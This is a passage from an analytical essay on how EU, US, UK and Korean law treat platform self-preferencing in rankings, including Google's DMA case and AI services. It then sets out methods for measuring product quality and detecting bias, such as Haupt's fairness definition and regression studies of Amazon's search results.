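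The DMA also shifts the task of proof to the gatekeeper, which must "ensure and demonstrate compliance" under Article 8(1). Alphabet reported in 2025 and 2026 that its March 2024 measures were sufficient and that it had made no further changes. The Commission had told it in March 2025 that it could either remove the functions that go beyond a search engine or give similar services the same prominence. The Commission concluded that Alphabet "could not have been unaware" of the breach.

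The Commission could probably justify the fine more simply because it did not have to prove effects, but the fine was small relative to Alphabet's turnover. The €460 million was about 0.13% of worldwide turnover of roughly €357 billion, compared with a legal maximum of 10%. The Commission treated the novelty of the case as a mitigating factor, since this was among its first decisions under the DMA.

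A rule that ignores effects can also forbid designs that users like. In De Cornière and Taylor's model, favouring one of two free websites can leave readers better off, but an investigator under Article 6(5) never has to check whether that is true in a given case. The EU accepted this risk in exchange for speed. A rival that sues for damages, by contrast, normally has to prove its own loss. In July 2026, nine years after the Commission's 2017 decision, a Stockholm court awarded Klarna damages for harm to its price-comparison business.

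### What better quality can still do under the DMA

Article 6(5) contains no exception for a better product, although the EU's lawmakers included exceptions in nearby provisions. Article 6(7), on access to a phone's functions, lets a gatekeeper take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of its system if it can justify them. Recital 10 states that ordinary competition rules allow efficiency and justification arguments, but that those rules should not affect a gatekeeper's duties under the DMA.

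Quality still matters in one way, because the article forbids only more favourable treatment. A gatekeeper that ranks every product by the same fair criteria has not favoured its own product if that product comes first. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, said that the best products should succeed "because they're better", not because of who owns the search engine.

Suppose the two cable shops with identical pages were both gatekeepers. Shop 1's own cable fails less often than its rivals', so it could probably stay first if the shop ranked all cables by price and failure rate under a published rule. Shop 2's cable fails more often, so the same rule would move it down. If shop 1 also gave its own cable a large photo and a comparison tool, and gave each rival a line of text, this would probably be a breach on the Commission's reasoning, even though the shop sells the best cable.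 An investigator needs a quality measure to judge the order of the list, but not to judge the photo and the tool.

Google's public defence is about quality. In PPC Land (2026), Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, argues that the company has to remove instant prices and direct availability for hotels, flights and restaurants to comply with the DMA. Thomas Höppner, a competition lawyer, had answered a similar claim in 2025, arguing that the DMA does not require Google to remove anything and that the removals were Google's own choice. The decision supports Höppner on the law, since it leaves Alphabet free to give others the same prominence. That doesn't mean sharing would be easy or cheap for Google, or that users would prefer the result.

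Google began rolling out a new European results page on 8 September 2026. Southern (2026), in *Google Rolls Out Redesigned Search Results Across The EEA*, reports that it affects searches for hotels, flights, transport and products. One specialised search engine now appears at the top, followed by two more with fewer details and then a carousel of hotels, airlines or restaurants without real-time prices (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google made EU search worse, and announced it*). Google called the redesign the biggest drop in quality in its search engine's history, but Stanciuc points out that every figure behind the claim comes from Google. Google's algorithm still decides the order, so it remains unclear whether the ranking is fair, even if the display is now equal.

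When the Commission announced the decision, it credited Google with substantial progress on its free results for shopping, hotels and flights, but it was still assessing the changes to shopping ads and sports. Industry groups were less satisfied, and the *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), published by the European railway association CER, said it was unresolved how compliance would work in practice. Google said in July that it was considering an appeal, though this would not suspend its duty to comply.

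### The United States: harm first, then quality

US monopolisation law requires a plaintiff to prove that a company has monopoly power and that its conduct harmed competition, not just one competitor. If the company credibly answers that the conduct improved its product, the plaintiff has to rebut that claim or show that the harm outweighs the benefit. Evidence on quality can therefore decide a US case, but it may hardly come up in an EU one.

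The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US competition authorities, investigated Google for much the same conduct as the European Commission did. In January 2013 it closed the search part of its inquiry without bringing a case. It concluded that Google had adopted the design changes mainly to improve its results, and that any damage to competitors was incidental. The FTC relied partly on click data, which suggested that users benefited from the new boxes. It also noted that other search engines had made similar changes.

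The click data are imperfect evidence of quality because people click more on whatever is at the top of the page. Many clicks on Google's box could mean that it was useful or only that it came first. A test has to separate these two explanations, for example by showing the same box in different positions to similar users.

A later case failed for lack of evidence of harm, before the court weighed quality. A group of US states led by Colorado argued that Google had held back specialised services such as Expedia and Yelp on its results page. In August 2023, a federal judge rejected this claim without a trial by granting Google summary judgment. The states had relied largely on an expert's opinion about what the conduct would do to competition, and the judge found no evidence in the record that it had weakened competition in the search markets they had defined. The European Commission had similarly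 lacked evidence of an effect on general search. The states' claim did not fail because Google lacked market power, since the same judge ruled a year later that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search through its contracts with phone makers and browsers.

The FTC's case against Amazon comes closer to the cable example. In September 2023, the FTC and 17 states accused Amazon of biasing its search results towards its own products over others that it knows are of better quality. Because the accusation includes Amazon's knowledge, an outside test showing that a rival's battery lasts longer would help, but Amazon's own return rates, customer ratings or internal test results would be stronger evidence, since they show both the quality gap and Amazon's awareness of it.

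That case is still pending. Its main claims are that Amazon punishes sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere and pushes sellers to use its warehouses. Proof of biased search results would support the wider argument that Amazon can make its shop worse and still profit, but it would probably not win the case alone.

### The United Kingdom: rules with an exemption for benefits

The UK's approach falls between the two. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a particular activity and then write conduct requirements for it. The Act expressly allows a requirement that stops the company from using its position to favour its own products. The CMA designated Google in general search in October 2025 and proposed a first set of requirements in January 2026, including one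 on ranking results fairly.

Before imposing a requirement, the CMA has to explain why it is proportionate and what it should achieve, so the argument about likely harm happens at that stage. To find a breach later, the CMA needs to show only that the company didn't comply.

The company can then rely on what the Act calls the countervailing benefits exemption. It has to satisfy the CMA that its conduct benefits users, that the benefits outweigh the harm to competition, that they could not be had without that conduct, and that effective competition remains. A better product could fully justify the conduct here. To rely on Walker's claim about instant hotel prices, for instance, Google would have to show how much users gain from them and why it couldn't show rivals' prices in the same way. The second point would be harder to prove, since Höppner's reply to Google is that other designs were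 available.

### South Korea: three cases about algorithms

The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) has brought several cases in which the evidence was the ranking algorithm. In 2020 it fined Naver, the country's largest search engine, about 27 billion won for adjusting its shopping search to rank products on its own marketplace higher and those on rival marketplaces lower. The Seoul High Court upheld the fine in 2022. In October 2025, the Supreme Court overturned that judgment and sent the case back because proof that Naver had changed its algorithm in its own favour was not enough to show that the changes had restricted competition.

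The KFTC used a different theory against Coupang, the largest online retailer, charging that it had attracted customers by deception. In 2024 it fined the company about 163 billion won for lifting its own goods in the search ranking and having employees write reviews of its own-brand products. The charge depends on what shoppers believed the ranking meant, and the KFTC could argue that they took a high position as a sign of popularity or quality. Coupang replied with the supermarket argument, that every retailer decides which goods to display prominently. It challenged the decision in the Seoul High Court, which in October 2024 suspended the KFTC's corrective order but left the fine payable in the meantime.

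The third case is about routing. Kakao Mobility runs the taxi app that most Koreans use and its own taxi franchise, Kakao T Blue. The app chooses a taxi for each passenger instead of showing a list. The KFTC fined the company in 2023, and the final amount was about 27 billion won. It found that the app had at first sent franchise taxis to passengers even when an independent taxi was closer. In 2020, the company changed the algorithm to favour drivers who accept a high share of the calls they receive. Franchise drivers accepted roughly 70% to 80% of calls and independent drivers about 10%, so the new rule had much the same result.

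Kakao Mobility argued that passengers get a car faster if the app avoids drivers who are likely to refuse. This could be true. Suppose each refusal adds 20 seconds to the passenger's wait. Independent taxis are three minutes away and accept one call in ten, so on average nine drivers refuse before one accepts, and the passenger waits six minutes in total. Franchise taxis are five minutes away but accept three calls in four, so the passenger waits just over five minutes, which is less than the wait for a closer independent taxi.

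The KFTC answered that the acceptance rates were not comparable because the app dispatched franchise drivers automatically, whereas independent drivers had to tap to accept. If independent drivers would accept half of their calls under the same conditions, the passenger would wait only three minutes and 20 seconds for one of them. The rule would then favour the franchise through a number that the platform itself had produced, as with Amazon's Prime label.

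In May 2025, the Seoul High Court cancelled the fine and the corrective order. It accepted that there were reasonable grounds for using acceptance rates and did not find it proven that the company had restricted competition. The KFTC said it would appeal to the Supreme Court. An investigator of any routing system can expect the same dispute. The operator will name a criterion that sounds neutral, such as speed or reliability, and the investigator has to check whether the operator's design determines how suppliers score on it.

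### How far the rules reach AI services

Google now answers many searches with AI Overviews, summaries at the top of the results page, or in AI Mode, where users can converse with the search engine. The July 2026 decision doesn't cover either. The Commission noted that Google had proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to both, and that talks would continue.

The Commission could apply the same three-part test to AI Overviews. An AI Overview that summarises pages found by crawling the web looks like the output of a search engine. One that lets the user compare hotels by price and start a booking looks more like the hotel box, and one that relies mainly on licensed data looks like the sports box. PPC Land reports that a Frankfurt court, in a case about AI Overviews, interpreted "separate product" narrowly but acknowledged that it is unsettled whether such summaries fall within the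 definition of a search engine. Even if an AI Overview is a separate service, an investigator would have to identify similar third-party services on the page and show that Google treats them worse.

The DMA deals with assistants on phones differently, through Article 6(7), which requires a gatekeeper to give others free and equally effective access to the functions its own services use. On 16 July 2026, the Commission adopted an order under that article on how Google must open Android to rival AI services. According to RPC's *EU Commission opens proceedings to aid Google*, a law firm's note on the opening of the case, the proceedings focused on the features used by Google's AI services, including its assistant Gemini.

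An investigator enforcing such a rule works from a list of functions. If Gemini can respond to a spoken wake word or act inside other apps, the investigator checks whether a rival assistant can do the same and how well the function works there. The investigator doesn't have to decide which assistant gives better answers. Article 6(7), unlike Article 6(5), has a security exception that Google can invoke, but Google has to justify each measure.

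A second order of the same date requires Google to share search data with rival search engines. The proceedings considered whether AI chatbot providers should also qualify for the data, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*. The Commission can use such orders to specify what a duty requires without finding a breach, as it did here, and the data order carries no fine. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google has challenged both orders in the General Court, citing privacy and security risks.

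The DMA's text could cover more AI services than it is currently applied to. Its list of platform services includes virtual assistants, its recitals mention products offered through them, and its ban on favourable ranking extends to routing. But the duties apply only to the services that the European Commission lists when it designates a gatekeeper. In 2023 it listed Alphabet's Google Play, Maps, Shopping, Search, YouTube, Android, Chrome and advertising services. The list contains no assistant, so Article 6(5) would not obviously apply if Gemini recommended Google's own products in its own app. The UK's designation of Google similarly includes AI Overviews and AI Mode but leaves out the Gemini assistant for now.

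Article 6(5), the DMA's ranking rule, applies only to gatekeepers. The usual thresholds include 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU, although the Commission can also designate a smaller company after an investigation. Cursor is not a gatekeeper, so the rule does not cover its Auto mode, which chooses between Cursor's own model and those of others. Microsoft is a gatekeeper, but the Commission's 2023 designation covered Windows and LinkedIn, not the cloud service in which its model router runs. Slaughter and May expects in *Competition Law in the Digital Age* (2026) that the Commission's review of the DMA may add duties for AI and cloud services.

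Until then, someone who suspects a router of bias has to rely mainly on general law. Competition law would require proof that the router's operator dominates a market, which is hard to show while developers can switch between many coding tools. Rules against misleading customers apply to companies of any size. If an operator advertises that its router picks the best model for each request, but the router favours the operator's own model when another is better, the advertising may be deceptive. Proving this requires a good measure of quality, because the advertised claim is about quality.

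### What each regime requires

| Regime | Whom it binds | Proof of harm | What better quality can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU competition law | Dominant companies | Required, though potential harm to competition is enough | Can justify the conduct if the company shows that consumers gain enough |
| DMA, Article 6(5) | Gatekeepers, in their listed services | Not required | Can explain a higher rank under criteria that apply to everyone, but does not excuse extra prominence |
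| US monopolisation law | Companies with monopoly power | Required, with evidence from a defined market | Can defeat the claim unless the plaintiff rebuts it or shows greater harm |
| UK conduct requirements | Companies the CMA designates | Not required for a breach, though the CMA must justify each rule in advance | Can exempt the conduct if the company shows that the benefits outweigh the harm and need that conduct |
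| Korean law on abuse of dominance | Dominant companies | Required, as the Naver judgment shows | Can supply a reasonable ground for the algorithm, as in Kakao Mobility's case |
| Korean law on deceiving customers | Companies of any size | Proof that the conduct could mislead customers | Can weaken the claim that the ranking misled them |

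## Choosing a measure of quality

Under most of these laws, a platform can argue that its own product ranks first because it is better, and an investigator needs an independent measure of quality to check that claim. The usual measures come from different sources, but a platform can influence all of them to some degree.

| Measure | Who controls it | What it misses | How a platform could shape it |
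|---|---|---|---|
| Price and delivery time | Sellers set prices, while the platform sets commissions and may run the deliveries | Durability, and anything else nobody records | Raise commissions, or reserve fast delivery for sellers who use its warehouses |
| Star ratings | Buyers give them, and the platform collects and displays them | Faults that appear after the review | Invite reviews for its own products, or have staff write them |
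| Clicks and purchases | The platform holds the records | Good products that few people saw, and later regret | Show its own products first |
| Blind human ratings | Whoever recruits the raters and writes their instructions | Wear, delivery and service | Change the questions until the answers suit it |
| Expert or laboratory tests | The testing body | Personal taste, and the many products nobody tests | Design its products around the test |

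### Recorded features and star ratings

Price and delivery time are easy to record, but the investigator still has to decide which features count as legitimate reasons for a high rank. Each one can account for part of the advantage that a platform's own products have. Jürgensmeier and Skiera started with the features a shopper can see, compared them with the ranking factors that Amazon discloses under an EU transparency rule, and then asked shoppers what influences their choices. Price influenced 86% of them, product reviews 80%, and Amazon's Prime delivery 58%. Only 9% cared who the seller was, apart from the seller's ratings. Asking shoppers is a useful check because a platform could disclose a ranking factor that its own products happen to have but few shoppers want.

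Star ratings match tested quality only loosely. According to CU Boulder's *Consumers’ trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016), Bart de Langhe and two colleagues compared the Amazon ratings of 1,272 products with scores from Consumer Reports, a US organisation that tests products. Within a pair of products, the one with the higher rating tested better only 57% of the time. Köcher and Köcher replicated the weak link in *Should We Reach for the Stars?*. Some of the gap may arise because buyers care about things the testers ignore, but the ratings did not predict second-hand prices either.

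De Langhe also found that buyers give higher ratings to expensive products and premium brands of the same tested quality. Relying on star ratings can therefore make a fair shop look biased. Suppose a shop's own-brand cable has 4.3 stars and a famous brand's has 4.6, but the own-brand cable is cheaper and lasts just as long. A shop that ranks by price and durability will put its own cable first, and an investigator who relies on stars may count that as favouritism.

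### A high rank creates its own evidence

Suppose a shop sells two identical cables, its own and a rival's. A thousand shoppers visit each week, of whom 10% buy whichever cable is listed first and 4% buy whichever is listed second. In the first week, the shop lists its own cable first and sells 100 of them, against 40 of the rival's. From then on, it ranks the cables by the previous week's sales, regardless of who supplies them.

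Suppose a marketplace ranks products by past sales and starts its own cable above an equally attractive rival. If the first position sells 100 cables a week and the second sells 40, the platform's cable stays first. After ten weeks it has sold 1,000 and the rival 400, and if one buyer in twenty writes a review, it has 50 reviews to the rival's 20. An investigator who uses past sales to measure quality will conclude that the platform's cable deserves its rank, but the same method would have favoured the rival if the rival had started first. Even a rival that was twice as attractive to buyers would sell only 80 a week from second place. It would have to be more than two and a half times as attractive to catch up.

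Real rankings use past sales. In *Behavioral Feature Boosting via Substitute Relationships for E-commerce Search*, Amazon researchers Dong, Momma and colleagues (2026) describe recent sales as a key input to the ranking at a large online shop they do not name. New products rank low because they have few sales. In one search for a fountain pen, a pen with one of the highest customer ratings on the list came eighth because it had sold little.

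They gave each new product the average sales figure of similar products, which moved the pen up to third place. In a four-week experiment, new products sold 0.35% more units than under the existing ranking, a small gain that the researchers judged by a lenient statistical standard. The method treats all new products alike, but on a hybrid platform it could credit the platform's own new product with the sales of the rivals it imitates.

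Early ratings can also influence later ones. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which researchers gave randomly chosen comments on a discussion site an artificial first up-vote, and later readers were more likely to up-vote them. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), which used Amazon purchase data, found that most recommendation systems gradually concentrate purchases on a small set of products. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that a feedback loop can also bring a good product to more buyers, and that it is hard to tell whether the product's popularity came from its quality or from the system.

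One partial solution is to look at what people do after they find a product. Salganik, Dodds and Watts had about 14,000 people listen to unknown songs on a website and download the ones they liked. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, a reanalysis of that experiment, found that a song's placement and popularity affected whether people listened to it, but not whether they then downloaded it. If shoppers behave similarly, the share of viewers who buy a cable is a better measure of its quality than its total sales. It is still imperfect, because people who scroll down to tenth place may be more eager to buy than those who look only at the first result.

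### Human raters and laboratory tests

Google's history shows why it matters who chooses the measure. FTC staff (2012) wrote in a memo on their Google investigation that the company used click data to improve its ordinary search results, but not to position its own specialised services. Marissa Mayer, then a Google executive, explained that these services would take too long to move up the page if clicks determined their position. Every new product has that problem, but Google let its own services avoid it and did not let rival sites do the same.

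The memo also describes Google's efforts in 2006 and 2007 to move comparison-shopping sites down its results. Google tested the change on raters, people it pays to judge search results, and they preferred the comparison sites to many of the shop pages that replaced them. Google then changed both the ranking and the test. The raters had been judging results one position at a time, and Google now asked them to consider the variety and usefulness of the whole page. They still disliked a version that sometimes removed every comparison site from the top ten. A version that kept the top two finally got a slightly positive score, and Google launched it.

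Google's explanation, according to MarTech's *FTC Report*, is that comparison sites were crowding out other results, were often of low quality and sent people from one list of results to another. Judging the whole page is a reasonable way to measure those problems. But because Google changed the question it asked raters at the same time as the ranking, we can't tell from the final score which change pleased them. An investigator should ask for the instructions from every round of testing, including the rounds that failed.

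Blind tests hide who supplies each product. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Sanders (2018), in *Consumer Misinformation and the Brand Premium*, set up tasting tables in a US supermarket chain, where 1,119 shoppers compared the store's own cookies, yogurt or ice cream with a leading brand. Before tasting, 44% expected to prefer the store's product, but 73% preferred it in the blind test. The shoppers chose to take part, so they may not represent everyone, but the large gap suggests that a store's own products can be better than their sales imply.

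Laboratory tests can show whether a cable is likely to break next year, which users can't judge from a brief trial, as long as the testers buy their samples as ordinary customers would and don't accept them from the platform. For AI models, the nearest equivalent is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with scored answers. Testers must also decide how much weight to give each result. Suppose the platform's cable scores 9 for durability and 6 for charging speed, and a rival's scores are the reverse. If durability counts for 60% of the total, the platform's cable wins by 7.8 to 7.2, and if it counts for 40%, the rival wins by the same margin. The investigator should report whether the winner changes under other reasonable weights.

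### Haupt's definition

Andreas Haupt's *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision* (2026) defines self-preferencing using buyers' behaviour as the measure of quality. Under this definition, a platform's ownership of a product may affect the product's rank only through a calibrated prediction of how buyers would respond to it at each rank. For example, if buyers prefer the platform's own cable to a rival's, the platform may rank its cable higher for that reason.

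For a given product, the symbols are:

- A is 1 if the platform supplies the product and 0 if a third party does;
- X is the product's recorded features, and C is the features and ownership of the products competing with it;
- R is the product's rank;
- Y is 1 if the buyer buys the product (or clicks on it) and 0 otherwise;
- Y′(r) is the predicted value of Y if the product were at rank r, and Y′ is the set of these predictions for all ranks.

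The predictions are calibrated if, for every rank r,

E[Y′(r) | X, A, C] = E[Y | X, A, C, do(R = r)].

E is the average, and the bar means "given". The term do(R = r) means that someone places the product at rank r, regardless of where the platform would normally put it. This matters because the products a platform usually puts first may differ from the rest in unrecorded ways. If 1,000 randomly chosen shoppers see a cable in first place and 100 buy it, the calibrated prediction for first place is 10%. Haupt proposes that platforms estimate these figures by randomising the ranking for a small share of visitors.

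The ranking is then free of preferencing if

A ⊥ R | Y′, C.

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Among products with the same predictions and the same competitors, knowing who owns a product should not help you guess its rank. Suppose the shop's own cable and a third-party cable are each predicted to sell to 10% of shoppers from first place and 4% from second, and each appears against the same competitor in many searches. If the shop's cable comes first in 90% of its searches and the third-party cable in 50%, the shop is favouring itself. If the shop's cable were predicted to sell to 14% from first place, it could come first more often without favouritism, but only as often as a third-party cable with the same predictions.

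Haupt adds a second condition, Y ⊥ Y′ | A, R, C, meaning that once A, R and C are known, the prediction should give no further information about what buyers do. This is too strict because C covers only the competing products. A useful prediction and the product's sales both depend on the product's own features, X, so they will move together unless X is also held fixed. Adding X to the conditioning variables fixes this.

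Earlier in the paper, Haupt describes self-preferencing more informally, using the contrast

E[Y(r, 1) | X] − E[Y(r, 0) | X],

where Y(r, 1) is the buyer's response at rank r if the platform owns the product and Y(r, 0) the response if it does not. Haupt suggests that this should be zero. But it compares buyers' responses and leaves out what the platform did. If shoppers trust the shop's brand, the difference is positive even when the shop ranks fairly. If they don't care who supplies their cables, it is zero even when the shop always puts its own first. The formal definition constrains the ranking itself, so an investigator should use that one.

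The formal definition forbids a platform from penalising its own products as well as from favouring them, though Haupt notes that a regulator could relax it to forbid only favouritism. A platform that uses several rankings, such as search results and a default offer, fails the definition if any of them does.

### The delivery badge

A badge such as Amazon's Prime label indicates that a product will probably arrive quickly. It is also a clue to ownership, because a platform can put it on all its own goods and on those of sellers who pay for its warehouses. A feature that partly reveals ownership is a proxy for it. A ranking that places products with the badge higher can favour the platform without using the seller's name.

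*Steering in One Click* (Raval, 2022) studied how Amazon chose the default seller for hundreds of thousands of products, and found that it favoured both its own retail business and its delivery business. Favouring the delivery business had much larger effects on the default price and on how often outside sellers became the default. An investigator who treats the delivery badge as an ordinary quality feature could therefore miss the more important of the two preferences.

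Haupt proposes a proxy screen. The platform measures how strongly each feature is associated with ownership, using either correlation or mutual information (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other). It publishes a threshold, τ, in advance. Features whose association is at or below τ may affect the ranking directly. The rest may affect it only through the prediction of buyers' responses, so the badge can help a product only to the extent that it makes buyers want the product.

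Suppose a shop lists 1,000 cables, 200 of them its own. All of its own cables carry the badge, and so do 200 of the other 800. The correlation between the badge and ownership is 0.61. Next-day delivery is available for 160 of the shop's own cables and 400 of the others, so its correlation with ownership is 0.24. With a threshold of 0.3, the shop could rank directly by next-day delivery but not by the badge.

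Haupt does not propose a value for τ, and a single cutoff can mislead. If the shop owned only 20 of the 1,000 cables and the proportions with the badge stayed the same, the correlation would fall to 0.24 and the badge would pass. But all of the shop's cables would still have the badge, compared with a quarter of the others, so the investigator should look at those two percentages too. Features that pass individually might still identify the shop's products when combined, so it is worth testing how well all the admitted features together predict ownership.

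A strict threshold will exclude some legitimate features, possibly even price, because own brands are often cheaper. Excluding price from the ranking does little harm if the predictions are good, since they already reflect how buyers respond to price. If the predictions are poor, it could push good offers down the page. The investigator should therefore choose τ based on the quality of the predictions and repeat the test with a few other values.

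The screen doesn't settle who should get the badge. If another carrier delivers just as fast but its parcels can't carry the badge, buyers will respond less to those products, so the predictions for them will be lower. Using actual delivery time instead of the badge lets other carriers get the same credit if they deliver as fast.

### Whether buyers' choices are an objective standard

Haupt uses buyers' behaviour to decide which products are similar, not to prove their merit. This matters when buyers can't see a fault. Suppose a shop's own cable fails within a year for 6% of buyers, and a rival's for 2%. If shoppers buy both equally often from the same position, Haupt's definition lets the shop treat the cables as equals. But the definition accepts any user action as the outcome, so an investigator could count only purchases that the buyer does not return within the year. If 100 of every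 1,000 shoppers who see each cable first buy it, about 94 would keep the shop's cable and 98 the rival's.

Past steering can also affect how buyers respond, and random ranking doesn't remove this effect. In the example of the identical cables, the shop's own cable had 50 reviews after ten weeks and the rival's had 20. If the shop now showed them in random order, more people would probably choose the shop's cable because it has more reviews. A perfectly calibrated prediction would then be higher for the shop's cable because the shop had favoured it before. Hiding the review counts during the experiment would help, though not with shoppers who already know the brand.

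Habit can also work against a platform's own products. In the week after the supermarket tasting, the store brand's share of the tasters' purchases rose by 15 percentage points, from 8 percent. Between the second and fifth months, the gain was only 2 points. Bronnenberg and colleagues think the tasters may have forgotten the result. Purchases in those later months were a poor guide to what the tasters had liked when they didn't know the brand.

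Buyers' choices can reflect a real preference for the platform's own products. In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) found that removing Amazon's own brands would reduce consumer surplus by 5.4% in the short run. They also found that ranking those brands lower would not increase consumer surplus, because some buyers prefer them and benefit from finding them easily. Such estimates infer value from choices, so they count trust in a brand as a benefit whether or not the product is better.

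An independent assessment can reveal faults that buyers overlook, and past rankings don't influence it, but it can't establish what people ought to want. Nearly everyone wants a cable that lasts, so for cables a laboratory result should probably count for more than purchases. Tastes in restaurants and music differ too much for a tester to name the best, so buyers' choices under a random ranking are the better guide. An investigator who uses both measures should decide before seeing the results which one counts when they disagree.

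## Comparing products with the same observed features

Outside investigators who can't see a platform's algorithm can still record the results it shows and compare the ranks of the platform's own products with those of third-party products that have the same recorded features. This method, called conditioning on observables, needs no sales data or cooperation from the platform.

### The procedure

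The investigator chooses a set of searches before seeing any results, runs them, and saves every listing with its position on the page. The investigator then records the features that could justify a high rank and marks the platform's own products. On Amazon, the test differs depending on whether "own" means a brand that Amazon owns, such as Amazon Basics, or anything that Amazon sells itself, including another company's batteries.

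The investigator then runs a regression, a calculation that finds how much weight each feature must have to predict the positions as closely as possible:

R = αA + βX + μ + ε

For each listing in each search:

- R is the position, with 1 at the top of the page;
- A is 1 for an own product and 0 for a third-party product;
- X is the recorded features, and β is the number of places that one unit of each feature is worth;
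- μ is a constant for each search, so that the regression compares only products that appeared in the same results;
- ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained;
- α is the average gap in places between own and third-party products with the same recorded features.

Lower position numbers are better, so a negative α means that the platform's own products rank higher. If α is −4, they rank four places higher.

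Suppose the regression finds that each extra euro moves a cable down two places and each extra tenth of a star moves it up one. A rival's cable at €9 with 4.4 stars is in 14th place. The shop's own cable costs €8 and has 4.5 stars, so it should be three places higher, in 11th. If it is in sixth, its price and rating don't explain the other five places. α is roughly the average of these gaps over all the shop's own products and all searches.

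Higher positions are worth more than lower ones, so it helps to run a second regression that predicts whether a product ranks in the top ten.

### Amazon's brands in real searches

For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay built a browser extension that recorded what 184 frequent Amazon shoppers in the US saw when they searched during 2022. The shoppers typed their own searches and got results tailored to them, including delivery times for their address. The data cover 228,281 listings from 3,019 searches. Only 594 of those searches returned any of Amazon's brands.

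In these 594 searches, Amazon's brands ranked 33rd on average and other products 43rd. But Amazon's brands were also cheaper, at $26 on average against $38, and had more than twice as many reviews, which may justify some of that ten-place lead. The researchers controlled for price, ratings, number of reviews, delivery speed and fees, availability, and how closely the product's title matched the search. They also marked sponsored listings, which sellers pay Amazon to promote and which provide a useful point of comparison.

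| Version of the regression | Places gained by Amazon's brands | Places gained by sponsored listings |
|---|---|---|
| Compares products within the same search | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| Adds the recorded features | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| Adds a marker for other major brands | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Leaves out special panels such as "Highly Rated" | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| Uses only searches that returned an Amazon brand | 2.9 | 8.3 |

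When the regression controls for the recorded features, Amazon's brands rank 3.8 places higher, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9 to 5.8. Being an Amazon brand raises a product's rank by a third to three-fifths as much as a paid promotion does, depending on the version of the regression. It also raises a product's chance of reaching the top ten by 2.8 percentage points, from an average of about 18%.

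Farronato and colleagues caution that they had no data on click or purchase rates, which might justify the higher positions. They have published their data and code, so anyone can rerun the regressions with other controls.

### One product, several sellers

Jürgensmeier and Skiera found almost no sign of self-preferencing on Amazon's German, French and British sites between May 2020 and January 2021. They measured each product's visibility, its share of all the exposure in the site's search results, rather than its position. The data firm SISTRIX calculates visibility from a product's positions in a million daily searches, giving more weight to popular searches and to positions that attract more clicks. The measure accounts for some positions being more valuable than others, but SISTRIX keeps its exact click formula secret.

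Their first study follows 2,276 products whose Buy Box, the default offer on a product's page, switched between Amazon and an outside seller. The regression gives each product its own constant, so it compares a product on days when Amazon was the default seller with the same product on other days. This controls for hidden differences in quality between products, because a product's own quality, such as how long a battery lasts, is the same whoever sells it.

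The equation predicts average visibility, V, as

E[V] = exp(δA + βX + μ + τ),

where A is 1 on days when Amazon is the default seller, μ is the product's constant and τ is a constant for each date. X contains the price, sales rank, number of reviews, product rating, seller rating and whether the offer has Amazon's Prime delivery label. Because of the exponential, δ translates into a percentage, 100 × (exp(δ) − 1). In the French sample of best-selling products, δ is 0.048, so Amazon's offers were 4.9% more visible.

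Without controls, best-selling products were 11% more visible in Germany, 22% in France and 39% in the UK when Amazon was the default seller. With controls, the differences were 4.3%, 4.9% and −4.0%. The French figure was the only one across eight samples that was statistically distinguishable from zero. If Amazon favoured no seller, eight independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive about a third of the time, so the French result is weak evidence of self-preferencing.

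The null results also vary in strength. For the best-selling products of all three countries together, the estimate is 1.6%, with an interval from about −4% to 8%, which makes a large advantage unlikely. The battery sample, with only 50 products, gave an estimate of 24% and an interval from −11% to 73%, which is consistent with anything from no favouritism to a great deal of it.

The second study compares each of 749 Amazon Basics products with up to five similar own-brand products from outside sellers. After controls, Amazon Basics products were 46% less visible in France, 48% less in the UK and 50% less in Germany. Taken at face value, these results mean that Amazon disadvantaged its own brand. Jürgensmeier and Skiera suggest that Amazon may have wanted to avoid looking biased, or may have made up for the low positions with advertising, since Amazon Basics had 2.9 times as much sponsored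 visibility as its competitors. The choice of controls may also explain much of the gap.

### Quality that the data leave out

Suppose a platform ranks products purely on quality, and each unit of quality raises a product two places. Its own products are 0.5 units better than third-party products in ways the data do not record. They will then rank one place higher than rivals with the same recorded features, and the regression will show a one-place advantage even though the platform has not favoured them. Collecting a million more searches would make this estimate more precise without removing the bias.

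In general,

measured advantage = places gained through favouritism + (places per unit of hidden quality × own products' average lead in hidden quality).

The lead is how much better the platform's products are in the hidden respect than rival products with the same recorded features. It can be negative. If the platform lifts its own products by one place, but they are 0.5 units worse in the hidden respect and this lowers them by one place, the measured advantage is 1 − 1 = 0 and the results don't show the favouritism. Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias, where "bias" means a systematic error in an estimate, not favouritism.

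The problem is hard to avoid because the platform knows more than the investigator. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, model a platform that ranks products by price and overall appeal to buyers, and may add a bonus for its own products. An investigator who observes only some of what makes a product appealing can mistake the effect of the rest for this bonus. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared the ranks of products with the same observed features among Amazon e-books, Expedia hotels and Spotify playlists, the results sometimes conflicted with those of an outcome-based test, which compares sales at equal ranks.

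It is uncertain whether Amazon's brands are better or worse than other products with the same recorded features. In a later experiment by Farronato and colleagues, participants said that they valued Amazon's brands $1.75 less, on average, than comparable products priced at $25. But from a model of participants' choices, the researchers estimated that shoppers valued those brands slightly more than other products, though less than major brands. In their simulations, ranking Amazon's brands lower did not help buyers. One simulation used the positions that the brands' recorded features would justify, which is the correction a regression would suggest.

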